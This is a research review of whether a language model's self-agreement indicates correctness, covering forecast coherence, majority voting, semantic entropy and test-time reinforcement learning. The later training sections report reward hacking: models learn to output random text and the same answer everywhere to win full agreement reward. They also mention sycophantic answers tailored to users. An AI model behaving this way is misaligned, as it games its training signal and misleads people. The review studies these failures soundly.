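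Recent models pass the simplest checks. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) tested whether the probabilities models gave to mutually exclusive outcomes were consistent, and whether a model gave Bitcoin at least as high a chance of exceeding $200,000 as of exceeding $220,000. Most models did very well on both tests. Models still differ in how well they follow harder rules, and Andrews and Sarkar found that incoherence rose when they added questions linking two stocks or several days.

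Forecasts can also contradict each other over time. A forecaster who expects to become more confident later should already be more confident now, so nobody should be able to predict the direction of a revision from the current forecast. *Martingale Score* (2025) tests this by fitting a line to the change in a model's probability against its starting value. A positive slope means the higher a forecast starts, the more it tends to rise. The ideal slope is zero, although a model that never revised its forecasts would also have a slope of zero.

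### How a forecaster can be coherent and wrong

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved in the 1930s that a set of forecasts is safe from Dutch books exactly when it matches some probability distribution over the possible outcomes. That distribution need not resemble the world. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every stock price will rise by exactly 150% is coherent. So is one who greatly overestimates a political party's support and then correctly derives the probability of every election result from that estimate.

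A forecaster who always follows base rates, meaning the frequencies of past events, passes for the same reason. In the stock experiment, such a forecaster would report how often each event had occurred over the previous 60 days. Proportions counted from a single record obey the rules of probability, so no bettor could profit from contradictions between them, even on a day when the news made a crash likely. The forecasts might contradict each other only if the base rates came from different records.

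Andrews and Sarkar's results suggest that this matters in practice. Adding the past frequencies to the prompt made GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts more coherent, while adding the company's name and a current headline made them less coherent. An evaluator who looked only at coherence would therefore prefer to leave the name and headline out of the prompt.

Answering 50% to everything is an even simpler strategy. Paleka and colleagues mention that it satisfies the rules on negation and rewording, and by their definitions it satisfies seven of the ten rules. One of the three it fails is the first rule in the table of correlations, because 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5. These three rules had the highest correlations with accuracy on the news questions, perhaps because a forecaster cannot satisfy them by keeping its answers near 50%. On the questions from forecasting sites, however, one of the three predicted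 accuracy poorly.

Extreme confidence can also make a model appear coherent. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, measured Dutch-book profits against small language models and trained some of them to be more coherent. One model with 7 billion parameters was nearly perfectly coherent, but it was also almost completely certain on most questions. Dragonevskiy concludes that some of the apparent coherence came from this overconfidence.

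Removing a contradiction improves accuracy in a limited sense. Dragonevskiy extends an earlier proof that replacing incoherent forecasts with the nearest coherent ones lowers their total squared error whatever happens. In the example with the American and Canadian laws, the nearest coherent forecasts to 0.4 and 0.6 are 0.5 and 0.5. If both events happen, or if B doesn't, the total squared error falls from 0.52 to 0.50. Almost all of the error remains because it comes from not knowing what the two governments will do.

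This may help explain why Paleka and colleagues had little success improving forecasts by correcting inconsistencies. Their program generated questions related to the original one, collected GPT-4o mini's forecasts for all of them, and returned a corrected forecast for the original question. The forecasts became more consistent under the rule used for the correction, but neither their consistency under other rules nor their accuracy reliably improved. The mathematical guarantee covers the set of forecasts as a whole, so any single forecast may get worse.

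Training a model to forecast has a more noticeable effect on consistency. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) compares the consistency of an 8-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning on forecasting. The test questions come from Paleka and colleagues and resolve by 2028. Training reduced arbitrage violations by 15% overall and by 75% for the rule on two events both happening, but the model became less consistent on negation.

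### Philosophical questions without an answer key

Unlike forecasting questions, which eventually get answers, philosophical questions may never get one. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld et al., 2025) calls a question conceptual if it has no accessible correct answer and no accepted method for finding one, but people can make progress on it by debating arguments. One example is whether humans have free will. Caspar Oesterheld has since tested whether a model's consistency on such questions indicates how well it reasons about them, in a preliminary experiment that a colleague shared on the forum LessWrong.

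Logical relations between philosophical claims are often less controversial than the claims themselves. In Newcomb's problem, a player can take either a closed box alone or both that box and an open one containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box only if it predicted that the player would leave the open box. Evidential decision theory, which judges an act by what it indicates about the outcome, recommends taking only the closed box. A model should therefore be at least as confident that this choice is right as that the theory is right, since the choice could also be right for other reasons. Oesterheld gives this example, but the experiment used only the simpler rule that two wordings of the same argument should receive the same rating on average.

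Oesterheld measured competence with the dataset by Cooper and colleagues, which contains short texts defending a position, critiques of those texts, and expert ratings of the critiques. The idea is that experts who disagree about a conclusion can still often agree on whether an objection to it is good.

One text in the dataset is meant to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. The argument is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, that all her beliefs are true, and that Bertie therefore ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". But that premise is only about what Aunt Dahlia believes, and three experts scored the critique between 0 and 0.05 out of 1. They gave between 0.95 and 1 to a critique that the moral claim is hidden in the second premise. The model Claude Opus 4 accepted the bad critique and rated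 its strength at 0.9. If it did so for every wording of the critique, it would be consistent but wrong.

Oesterheld had models write 398 slight rewordings of critiques and approved each by hand. Each model then rated every wording 20 to 40 times. Even if two wordings receive the same rating in the long run, their averages over a limited number of samples will differ by chance, so Oesterheld squared the difference between the averages and subtracted the amount expected from chance. With n samples of each wording, that amount is the sum of the variances of the two wordings' ratings, divided by n.

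The result still favours a model that gives every critique nearly the same rating. Oesterheld therefore divided it by the variance of the model's ratings across the whole dataset. However, a model can inflate that variance by giving many ratings of exactly 0 or 1.

Oesterheld measured incompetence by how often a model ranked two critiques of the same text in the opposite order from the expert, with more weight on pairs that the expert considered far apart. Across 32 models, the correlation between inconsistency and this ranking error was 0.19, which is too small to distinguish from chance, and 0.38 after Oesterheld removed one extremely inconsistent model. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small model, was among the most consistent.

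Comparing different models cannot show that consistency itself is informative, because more capable models tend to do better on both measures. Oesterheld therefore also varied the prompt and temperature within a single model. For GPT-5 Nano, the correlation across 116 such variants was 0.24, which is unlikely to be chance but accounts for only about 6% of the variation in ranking error. For Claude Haiku 3, it was 0.03 across 105 variants, and Oesterheld could not collect more data because Anthropic had retired the model. The GPT-5 Nano measurements were noisy, so the true relationship may be stronger. Choosing the most consistent of many prompts is also a much cruder method than training a model to be consistent.

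Another difficulty is that the expert ratings are opinions, and one researcher, Emery Cooper, had rated 946 of the 951 critiques in the 2025 version of the dataset. The case for trusting the ratings rests largely on agreement between experts. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (2026), Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues report that experts agreed with each other much more than with the models. For about 50 of the arguments, four to six people gave ratings independently and then discussed them for seven to eight hours in total. But these experts might share assumptions that discussion among themselves would not reveal.

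The index combines expert ratings with a new set of consistency tests, such as whether a model gives A at least as high a probability as A and B together. Models generated nearly 14,000 of these tests, but the index uses only the 567 that the researchers checked by hand. Cooper and colleagues treat inconsistency on a set of questions as a reason not to trust a model's reasoning about those questions. They give agreement with the expert ratings a weight of 60%, the consistency tests 20%, and decision theory questions that have an answer key 20%.

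## Asking the same model many times

Asking a model the same question many times and checking whether the answers match is easier than testing for contradictions, which requires a second question whose answer is logically tied to the first. But matching answers are evidence of correctness only if the model's mistakes vary from one sample to the next.

### Voting over chains of reasoning

Language models often solve problems better when they write out their reasoning before answering, which researchers call chain-of-thought prompting. Until 2022, software usually took the most probable piece of text at every step, which produces a single solution. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, proposed a vote instead:

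1. Show the model a few worked examples, so that it writes out its reasoning.
2. Sample many solutions to the same problem, 40 in the main experiments.
3. Ignore the reasoning and return the final answer that occurs most often.

In one problem, Henry makes a 60-mile bike trip, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the model must find the distance between the stops. The most probable solution from Google's PaLM-540B left out the last 15 miles and gave 40. Sampled solutions reached the correct answer, 25, by computing either 60 − 20 − 15 or 45 − 20. Choosing the most common answer relies on the hypothesis that correct solutions tend to end in the same answer even when their reasoning differs, while incorrect ones agree less.

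Voting raised PaLM-540B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%. UL2-20B, the smallest of the models, improved only from 4.1% to 7.3%. Five or ten samples usually produced most of the gain. All the models date from 2022 or earlier.

Wang and colleagues called their method self-consistency, a name that now also refers to the rate of agreement. They found that this rate was highly correlated with accuracy on GSM8K, and suggested treating low agreement as a sign that the model is unsure. But a high rate does not show that the reasoning is correct. PaLM-540B correctly answered no in two samples when asked whether Albany, Georgia, is the most populous Albany in the United States, but one of them relied on inexact populations for that city and Albany, New York.

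### Measuring disagreement by meaning

Software can easily match numbers or option letters, but free-text answers such as "Paris" and "It's Paris" can differ in wording and mean the same thing. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues therefore grouped answers by meaning before measuring how much they varied (*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, 2024). They wanted to detect confabulations, which they define as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, when asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets, a model may correctly name the protein variant KRAS G12C on one run and wrongly name G12D on the next.

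The method first samples several answers, ten in the main experiments. A language model then checks whether two answers imply each other, and if so, the software puts them in the same group. Finally, it computes the entropy of the groups, a standard measure of spread. In the simplest version, if pᵢ is the share of answers in group i, the semantic entropy is

−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

Suppose a model gives ten differently worded answers about sotorasib, of which six mean G12C, three mean G12D and one means G12V. The semantic entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.90. If all ten mean G12C, it is 0. Counting every wording as a separate answer would give ln 10, or about 2.30, in both cases. But semantic entropy is also 0 if all ten give the same wrong answer, G12D.

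Researchers often test such methods with the AUROC, the probability that a method gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A perfect method scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy averaged 0.79, while an entropy measure that ignored meaning and a probe trained on labelled answers both averaged 0.69. The models were versions of LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral from 2023.

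The results depend on how the software groups the answers. When a model sometimes gave the launch date of a television service as 1998 and sometimes as 1 October 1998, the method put the two answers in separate groups and wrongly classified them as a confabulation.

Farquhar and colleagues explicitly excluded consistent errors, such as misconceptions that a model learned from its training data. They inferred from the method's success that arbitrary errors were a major part of errors at the time. How well the method works for a later model depends on whether that is still true.

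### What a vote converges on

Repeated samples are independent in the sense that no run affects the next, so each answer is a fresh draw from the same probabilities. A vote among enough samples will therefore return the answer the model is most likely to give. If the right answer has a probability of 0.3 and one wrong answer has 0.5, a single sample is right 30% of the time, but a vote among many samples is almost never right.

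Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured how often this happens on GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science questions that Ding also used. The paper tested two small models from 2024, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. Compared with one sample, voting among 64 samples lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Yet average accuracy rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. This is possible because a question the model gets right 10% of the time can lose at most 10 points, while one it gets right half the time can gain up to 50.

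High agreement did not show where voting would help. On the questions with the highest agreement, the most common answer was right 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama. Llama did worse on these questions than on its low-agreement ones. Bahuguna also measured how strongly Qwen preferred its chosen option in each sample. Even in samples that disagreed with the most common answer, the chosen option was typically at least 700 million times as probable as the next most probable one. A model can evidently give almost all the probability to one answer at the end of one chain of reasoning and to a different answer at the end of the next.

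### How well agreement tracks correctness

Ding collected a much larger set of 265,000 samples from 53 participants in a graduate computer science course. The participants asked each question 50 times, using OpenAI's GPT-4.1 or one of its smaller versions, mini and nano, all released in 2025. The questions came from GPQA Diamond and from AIME, a mathematics competition in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.

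The rank correlation between agreement and whether the majority answer was right ranged from 0.20 to 0.38 on GPQA and from 0.31 to 0.59 on AIME. The higher range on AIME fits the formula for two agreeing witnesses, since wrong answers are less likely to match among AIME's thousand options than among GPQA's four.

Guessing also limits how informative agreement can be on multiple-choice questions, as Althoubi shows with Gemma 3 12B, a 2025 Google model. The model answered 38.6% of the GPQA questions correctly. If each answer is either reliably correct or a uniformly random guess among the four options, only about 18% are reliably correct, and more than half of the correct answers are lucky guesses. No signal computed from the model's own output can distinguish lucky guesses from unlucky ones, so the AUROC of any such signal is at most 0.735. Agreement had an AUROC of 0.605.

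The full GPT-4.1 was the most self-consistent model in Ding's main study. On GPQA, at least 80% of its samples agreed in 77% of entries, where an entry is one participant's 50 samples for one question. The majority answer was wrong in 48% of these high-agreement entries. GPT-4.1-mini reached 80% agreement in fewer entries (62%), but its majority answer was wrong in only 36% of them. Its overall accuracy was also slightly higher, so an evaluator who preferred the more consistent model would have chosen the less accurate one.

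The participants wrote their own prompts, and nobody recorded the exact model versions, so Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions with fixed versions from April 2025. GPT-4.1's answers were again more consistent than mini's, but this time the two models were equally accurate. A few of the GPQA questions may have wrong answer keys, which would exaggerate the error rates.

Some of the agreement reflected the order of the options. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1's majority answer had the same content under every ordering for only 56% of the questions, and mini's for 35%. Fifty samples that all choose C may therefore be weak evidence of what the model would choose if that answer moved to A. Evaluators can reduce this problem by shuffling the options between samples.

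A smaller test of Anthropic's models used ten samples per question. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of GPQA questions and was wrong on 36% of those. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on 20% of its high-agreement questions and had a rank correlation of 0.74, higher than any GPT-4.1 model's.

*Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses Ding's data to find out why wrong answers agree. It uses other participants' runs to estimate how likely each wrong answer to a question is, then simulates independent samples with those probabilities. If the simulated samples agree as much as the real ones, a stable preference for one wrong answer is enough to explain the agreement.

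The simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement in wrong runs on GPQA and 59% to 78% on AIME. Letting the preferences vary from run to run more than accounted for the rest. Zhang and colleagues also tested five newer open models from the Qwen3.5, Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4 series, where stable preferences explained nearly all the agreement. Taking more samples measures a stable preference more precisely but does not show whether it is correct.

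Agreement can still save money by determining when to stop sampling, even if it isn't taken as evidence that an answer is correct. In a simulation on the GPT-4.1 data, Ding stopped sampling once a consensus formed. This used 60% fewer samples on average, and the majority answers were wrong no more often than with all 50 samples.

### Reasoning and larger models

Better models make fewer mistakes, but their mistakes may be more alike. Althoubi measured this similarity as the probability that two wrong answers to the same question match. If five of eight sampled answers are wrong, and those five are 12, 12, 12, 15 and 20, then three of the ten possible pairs match, so the probability is 0.3.

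Althoubi compared two models with reasoning on and off, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, both from 2025. Since only the mode changes, differences in training cannot explain the result. For three of the five question sets, the table gives the probability that two wrong answers match. MATH-500 contains competition mathematics problems.

| Question set | Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
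| MATH-500 | Qwen3-8B | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-32B | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AIME | Qwen3-8B | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| AIME | Qwen3-32B | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| GPQA Diamond | Qwen3-8B | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| GPQA Diamond | Qwen3-32B | 0.61 | 0.74 |

A model gets fewer questions wrong when it reasons, and the ones it still gets wrong might be questions with one tempting mistake. Althoubi checked this by keeping only questions that a model got wrong at least twice with reasoning on and at least twice with it off. Wrong answers still matched each other more often with reasoning on in all nine comparisons that had enough data.

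Reasoning also made the matching errors matter less. Fewer than half the samples were right on 14% of questions, down from 37% without reasoning. On the remaining questions, the vote is nearly always right however the errors are spread. On MATH-500, a vote among eight samples made about a quarter fewer errors than a single sample, in models with and without reasoning.

On those problems, agreement was a strong signal, with an AUROC of 0.92 for Qwen3-8B with reasoning and 0.95 without. Althoubi tried giving more weight to confident samples in 280 combinations of method, model and question set, and none significantly beat a plain majority vote. Wang and colleagues had similarly found that weighting votes by their probability made little difference.

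Tan and colleagues studied how model size affects errors on science questions from the SciQ dataset and trivia questions from TriviaQA. They tested nine models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 series of 2024, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples. But the number of self-consistent errors, where all 16 answers were wrong in the same way, stayed about the same or rose slightly. As models grow, an evaluator who relies on repetition will therefore miss a larger share of the remaining errors.

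### Detecting errors that never vary

Tan and colleagues also tested whether other detectors could find self-consistent errors. One used the probability of the answer's text, and another asked the model whether its own answer was true. They compared these with semantic entropy and a probe that reads the model's activations. The table gives each detector's AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B on the science questions.

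| Detector | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Model's judgement of its own answer | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe trained on trivia questions | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| The same probe combined with a second model's | 0.94 | 0.83 |

Semantic entropy does worse than chance at telling self-consistent errors, which are wrong answers with the same meaning in every sample, from correct answers. These errors have an entropy of 0, the lowest possible value. Correct answers sometimes vary in meaning, so on average they look less reliable.

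The last row of the table shows the remedy Tan and colleagues propose. They feed the first model's answer into a second model, train another probe on the second model's activations, and take a weighted average of the two probes' scores. They use a second model because different models tend to make different self-consistent errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

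The size of the improvement depends on the second model. For answers by Qwen2.5-7B, adding Llama 3.1 70B raised the AUROC from 0.825 to 0.879, while adding a smaller Qwen model raised it only to 0.836. Both probes are trained on answers already marked right or wrong, so this remedy needs ground truth for at least some questions. The probes in the table were trained on trivia and still worked on science, which suggests that the labels need not cover the same subject.

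### Agents that repeat a task

An agent is a model that works through a task in several steps, using tools such as a search engine. Its runs can differ in their steps as well as their answers. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) had agents answer 200 questions from HotpotQA, each requiring facts from more than one document. Four models attempted each question ten times: Llama 3.1 70B from 2024, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro from 2025.

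When a model used at most two different sequences of actions in its ten runs, it was right 82% to 87% of the time, depending on the model. When it used four or more, it was right 41% to 65% of the time. Easy questions explain some of this gap, because models are both more consistent and more accurate on them. After Mehta controlled for difficulty, the relationship between consistency and accuracy remained significant for every model except Claude.

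On the hardest questions, all four models were 9 to 16 points more accurate when they were consistent, when Mehta scored answers by the words they shared with the reference answer. Under the first scoring method, three of the four had scored lower when they were consistent. This was an artefact of the method, which accepted an answer only if it contained the reference answer or was contained in it. For example, it rejected "Pasek and Paul" because the reference answer was "Pasek & Paul".

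Even so, many consistent answers to hard questions were wrong. Of 61 such answers, 52 were marked wrong in the original scoring, and one person who reviewed those 52 judged about 70% to be real mistakes. This is not surprising, since hard questions are defined as those that models usually get wrong. But an operator without an answer key cannot tell which questions are hard.

A vote among three runs improved accuracy by at most two points. Mehta attributes this to early mistakes, such as searching for the wrong person, that commit the rest of a run to a wrong answer. With answers given only when all three runs agreed, three of the models were right on 87% to 88% of the questions they answered, a gain of 6 to 14 points, but they left 38% to 46% of the questions unanswered. Gemini 3 Pro gained only about one point.

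Agreement between runs also predicted failures better than the models' stated confidence did. Across the three models, agreement had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.74, while stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.48 to 0.55, which is close to chance.

### Polling several models

If one model consistently prefers a wrong answer, votes from other models might correct it. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues tested this in *Consensus is Not Verification* (2026) with five open models from 2025: Gemma 3 4B, two sizes of OpenAI's GPT-oss, and two of Qwen3. For each question, they collected 25 answers from each model and also pooled all 125. The 335 yes-or-no questions covered general knowledge, common sense, expert knowledge and future events.

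Neither kind of vote consistently improved accuracy. On the general knowledge questions, voting raised the smaller GPT-oss model's accuracy from 74% to 80% but left the larger Qwen3 model's at 70%. The question sets had at most 100 questions each, too few to rule out modest gains. The 95% confidence interval for the 80% ran from 72% to 88%.

By the formula for agreeing witnesses, yes-or-no questions are the least favourable setting for polling, because there is only one wrong answer and so all errors agree. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues, however, describe them as the most favourable. The researchers accept that taking many samples helps in mathematics, but attribute this to programs that can verify the answers. The large number of possible wrong answers seems a better explanation, because Wang and colleagues' vote gained 18 points on GSM8K without such a program.

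Different models also make the same errors when more wrong answers are available. On mathematics problems that several models got wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time. Some of this agreement has nothing to do with knowledge. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues showed models 10,000 strings of random characters, which had no right answer, and told them to choose A, B, C or D. Some pairs of models agreed well above chance, with a correlation of up to 0.35.

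These figures can't be compared directly with the 9.6% overlap that Tan and colleagues found, which is a share of all the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors, including any that the other model answered correctly. Ding counted only questions that both models got wrong. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 of the GPQA questions and gave the same wrong answer on ten, about twice as many as their general preferences for certain option letters would produce. A second model can expose an error when it answers correctly, but when both models are wrong, they may well give the same wrong answer.

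## Training a model to agree with itself

Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself strengthens whatever makes its answers match, which may be knowledge of the subject or a habit of giving the same answer to every question. The two are hard to tell apart early in training, because a model that gets most questions right also becomes more accurate as it becomes more consistent.

### Using the majority answer as the label

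Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, proposed test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model on the same questions it will have to answer, but without the correct answers. For each question, the software goes through four steps:

1. Sample 64 answers from the model.
2. Treat the most common answer as the correct one.
3. Keep 32 of the samples, and give each a reward of 1 if it matches that answer and 0 if it doesn't.
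4. Adjust the model so that samples with above-average rewards become more likely and the others less likely.

The updated model then votes again, so the labels can change as training goes on.

Suppose a model gives the correct answer, 25, to the problem about Henry's bike trip in 60% of samples. The majority is right, so the correct samples earn the reward and become more common. If the same model answers the car wash riddle with "walk" in 60% of samples and with the correct answer, "drive", in 40%, the wrong samples earn the reward and the correct ones become rarer.

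He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, calculate how far this can go. If training against one vote ran to completion, it would multiply the odds of the majority answer by a constant factor, which depends on how strongly the developers penalise changes to the model. With a factor of 2, the two questions develop like this:

| Votes so far | Samples that match the majority | Correct on the bike trip | Correct on the riddle |
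|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 25% |
| 2 | 86% | 86% | 14% |
| 3 | 92% | 92% | 8% |
| 4 | 96% | 96% | 4% |

Agreement rises from 60% to 96%, while average accuracy on the two questions stays at 50%. Real training takes smaller steps, but He and colleagues prove that the majority answer's probability approaches 1 if the majority answer never changes and every step makes that answer more likely. They also used a related reward for confidence to train a small 2025 model, Qwen3-1.7B, on 25 maths problems, one at a time. On 22 problems, training only strengthened the model's initial preference, and on the other three it changed whether the model's most probable answer was right.

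The majority can change while the vote is still close. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines the problems that Llama 3.2 3B got wrong at the end of training. At the start, the correct answer received about 58% of the votes on these problems. By the final third of training it received almost none, and once the correct answer had been lost in this way, it rarely recovered.

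### Large gains from unreliable labels

Zuo and colleagues raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 AIME competition, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. However, the model's accuracy on GPQA Diamond fell from 29.1% to 27.7%, and none of the six models in the main experiment gained more than five points on that benchmark. One possible reason is that wrong answers match more often when a question has only four options.

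On AMC, another set of competition problems, a model with 1.5 billion parameters ended training more than 20 points above the accuracy of a majority vote among the original model's samples. Training that only strengthened each initial majority could not have exceeded that accuracy, so training on some questions must have improved the answers to others.

This improvement doesn't always depend on correct labels. He and colleagues trained a model on 32 problems for which nearly all the initial majority answers were wrong. After 100 steps none of the labels was right, but accuracy on two other sets of problems still improved. One explanation they cite for early gains is that models learn to present answers in the expected format. Some of the improvement in these experiments may therefore be weak evidence of how informative the vote is.

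Zuo and colleagues give a different explanation, which they call a "lucky hit". At the start of training on AIME, only 37% of the majority labels were right, but 92% of the rewards matched those an answer key would have given. Suppose that of 64 samples, ten give the same wrong answer, four are right and 50 give various other wrong answers. The label is wrong, but the 50 scattered errors still correctly receive a reward of 0, so 78% of the rewards are correct. This percentage overstates the quality of the training signal, because all the positive rewards go to a wrong answer and the four correct samples receive 0. Lucky hits are also less common when a model's errors are concentrated on one answer, as they tend to be in models that reason.

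### The collapse

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of reward on larger sets of questions. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of maths problems and tested it on three others. At its best, the model was about twice as accurate as before training, and on two of the training sets it did about as well as a model trained with correct answers.

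The third training set, DAPO, contains about 17,400 harder problems. Accuracy on the test problems at first rose about as fast as it did in training with correct answers. It peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell steeply, while the model trained with correct answers kept improving slowly. The self-reward, the share of samples that matched the majority answer, jumped when accuracy collapsed. The collapsed model wrote essentially random text, followed by nearly the same final answer to every question.

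Shafayat and colleagues point out that this strategy is optimal because it always earns the full reward. On a hard set of problems, it may also be easier to learn than the mathematics needed to solve them.

He et al. tested whether better settings would prevent the collapse. They compared five rewards based on a model's agreement or confidence, and varied the temperature, the number of samples, the amount of data per update and the penalty for moving away from the original model. Nearly every run eventually got worse. The most stable settings for the majority reward delayed the collapse to about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data. Rewarding the probability of the whole text instead led to very short answers, and rewarding low entropy led to repetition.

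The number of training questions mattered more. With 32 or 128 questions, training remained stable for all 600 steps, but with 512 or more, the model learned to exploit the reward. This may be why test-time training on small exams looks safe. Once all samples for a question agree, they receive the same reward, so none is above average and the model learns nothing more from that question. In a small set, this soon happens for every question.

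### Why more questions make it worse

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Peize Ding, 2026) uses a simplified model of many yes-or-no questions to explain why adding questions can lead a model to give the same answer to all of them. In it, some parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, affect the answer to only one question. Others shift all the answers towards yes or no together. With N questions, the parameters for a single question receive 1/N of the training signal, but the shared parameters receive the signal from every question.

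Suppose the vote is among three samples and a model answers yes with probability p. The average push towards yes is then proportional to

p(1 − p)(2p − 1),

which is negative, and so a push towards no, when p is below one half. Consider one question where the model answers yes 60% of the time and another where it answers no 60% of the time. The two pushes are 0.048 in opposite directions, so they cancel out. Now let a chance fluctuation shift both questions towards yes, to 65% yes and 55% no. The push towards yes grows to 0.068, and the push towards no shrinks to 0.025. The shared parameters move further towards yes, which enlarges the shift.

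If the model is already 90% sure of each answer, the opposite happens. A shift to 92% yes and 88% no leaves the push towards no stronger, at 0.080 against 0.062, and the shift dies out. The dividing line is at about 79%. Each question's own training eventually takes it past this line, but with more questions this takes longer, and the shared shift has more time to grow. Collapse begins at roughly

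N = ln(1/δ) / (λ²G)

questions, where δ is the size of the initial fluctuation, λ is the strength of the shared influence, and G is smaller the more confident the model is at the start.

Peize Ding tested the idea on a small network of the type used in language models. Removing the shared influence prevented the collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back. But the theory's predictions for individual runs were correct no more often than always predicting collapse would have been.

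### What delays the collapse

Shafayat and colleagues found three measures that help. The first is to stop training when accuracy peaks, which an evaluator can detect with correct answers for 1% of the DAPO problems. The second is to label the problems once, by majority vote over the original model's answers, and keep those labels fixed. Because the labels differ from question to question, a model that always gives the same answer no longer earns the full reward. Training with fixed labels was more stable and about as effective. The third is to train only on the easiest third of the problems, which the researchers could select without an answer key by the size of the majority. With this subset, the model kept improving over three passes through the data.

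Later methods build on similar ideas. *Co-rewarding* (2025) uses a second view of the data and separates the reward from the current version of the model. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a majority answer as a label only if the consensus is strong. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses tools to check the answers, which adds evidence from outside the model.

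Preventing a collapse seems easier than reversing one. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) reports experiments with 64 multiple-choice questions and a setting that encourages a model to explore different answers. Collapsed models recovered only when this setting was clearly higher than the level at which they had collapsed.

### Paying people to agree

Economists faced the same problem when they tried to pay people for honest opinions that nobody could check. In 2005, Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed peer prediction, in which a person's payment depends on how well their report predicts someone else's.

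The simplest version pays two restaurant reviewers $1 each if their verdicts match. Suppose half of all restaurants are good and each reviewer independently judges a restaurant correctly 80% of the time. If both are honest, they match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that neither reviewer can gain by changing strategy alone. A reviewer who liked the food has a 68% chance of matching by saying so and a 32% chance by lying. But it is also an equilibrium for both reviewers to always say "good" without visiting the restaurant, and this pays $1 every time. More elaborate payment rules can make honesty an equilibrium in more situations, but they do not by themselves remove the uninformative equilibria.

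Agreement is easier to reach for a language model in training than for the two reviewers, who have to coordinate on "good". All the model's samples come from the same parameters, so a single update can move them all towards the same answer.

In 2013, Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed rewarding two reviewers for how often their reports match on the same item, minus how often they match on different items. Honest reviewers match 68% of the time on the same restaurant and 50% of the time on two different restaurants, so they earn $0.18 on average. Reviewers who always say "good" match 100% of the time in both cases and earn nothing. The method fails if the reviewers can coordinate on an irrelevant feature that varies between restaurants. If half of all restaurants have a red sign and both reviewers call exactly those good, they earn $0.50 on average.

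Peize Ding tried a similar remedy, with a similar result. Rewarding the network for varied answers across the training questions stopped it from drifting towards a single answer, but it settled on another shared pattern unrelated to the task, and accuracy still suffered.

### The case for optimising consistency

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, argue that developers should train for consistency much more than they do. Ordinary training scores each output separately, but some faults are visible only when outputs are compared. For example, a sycophantic model may give incompatible answers to users who favour different views, though each answer looks reasonable on its own.

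The proposal by Pres and colleagues covers much more than repeated answers to one question. A developer chooses a consistency rule, like those Fluri and colleagues used for testing, and trains the model with a penalty for breaking it. The same approach could make a model's descriptions of itself, such as its predictions of which requests it will refuse, match its behaviour. They argue that this is practical because judging whether two answers are consistent is often easier than writing a good answer.

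They also anticipate the problem of collapse. A model could satisfy a consistency rule by becoming so cautious that it never contradicts itself, so they advise against training on consistency alone. They suggest either combining it with ordinary training objectives or adding it afterwards with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In the first case, training maximises

L + λC,

where L measures performance on ordinary data or rewards, C measures consistency, and λ sets the balance. An always-"walk" model would have a perfect C but a poor L.

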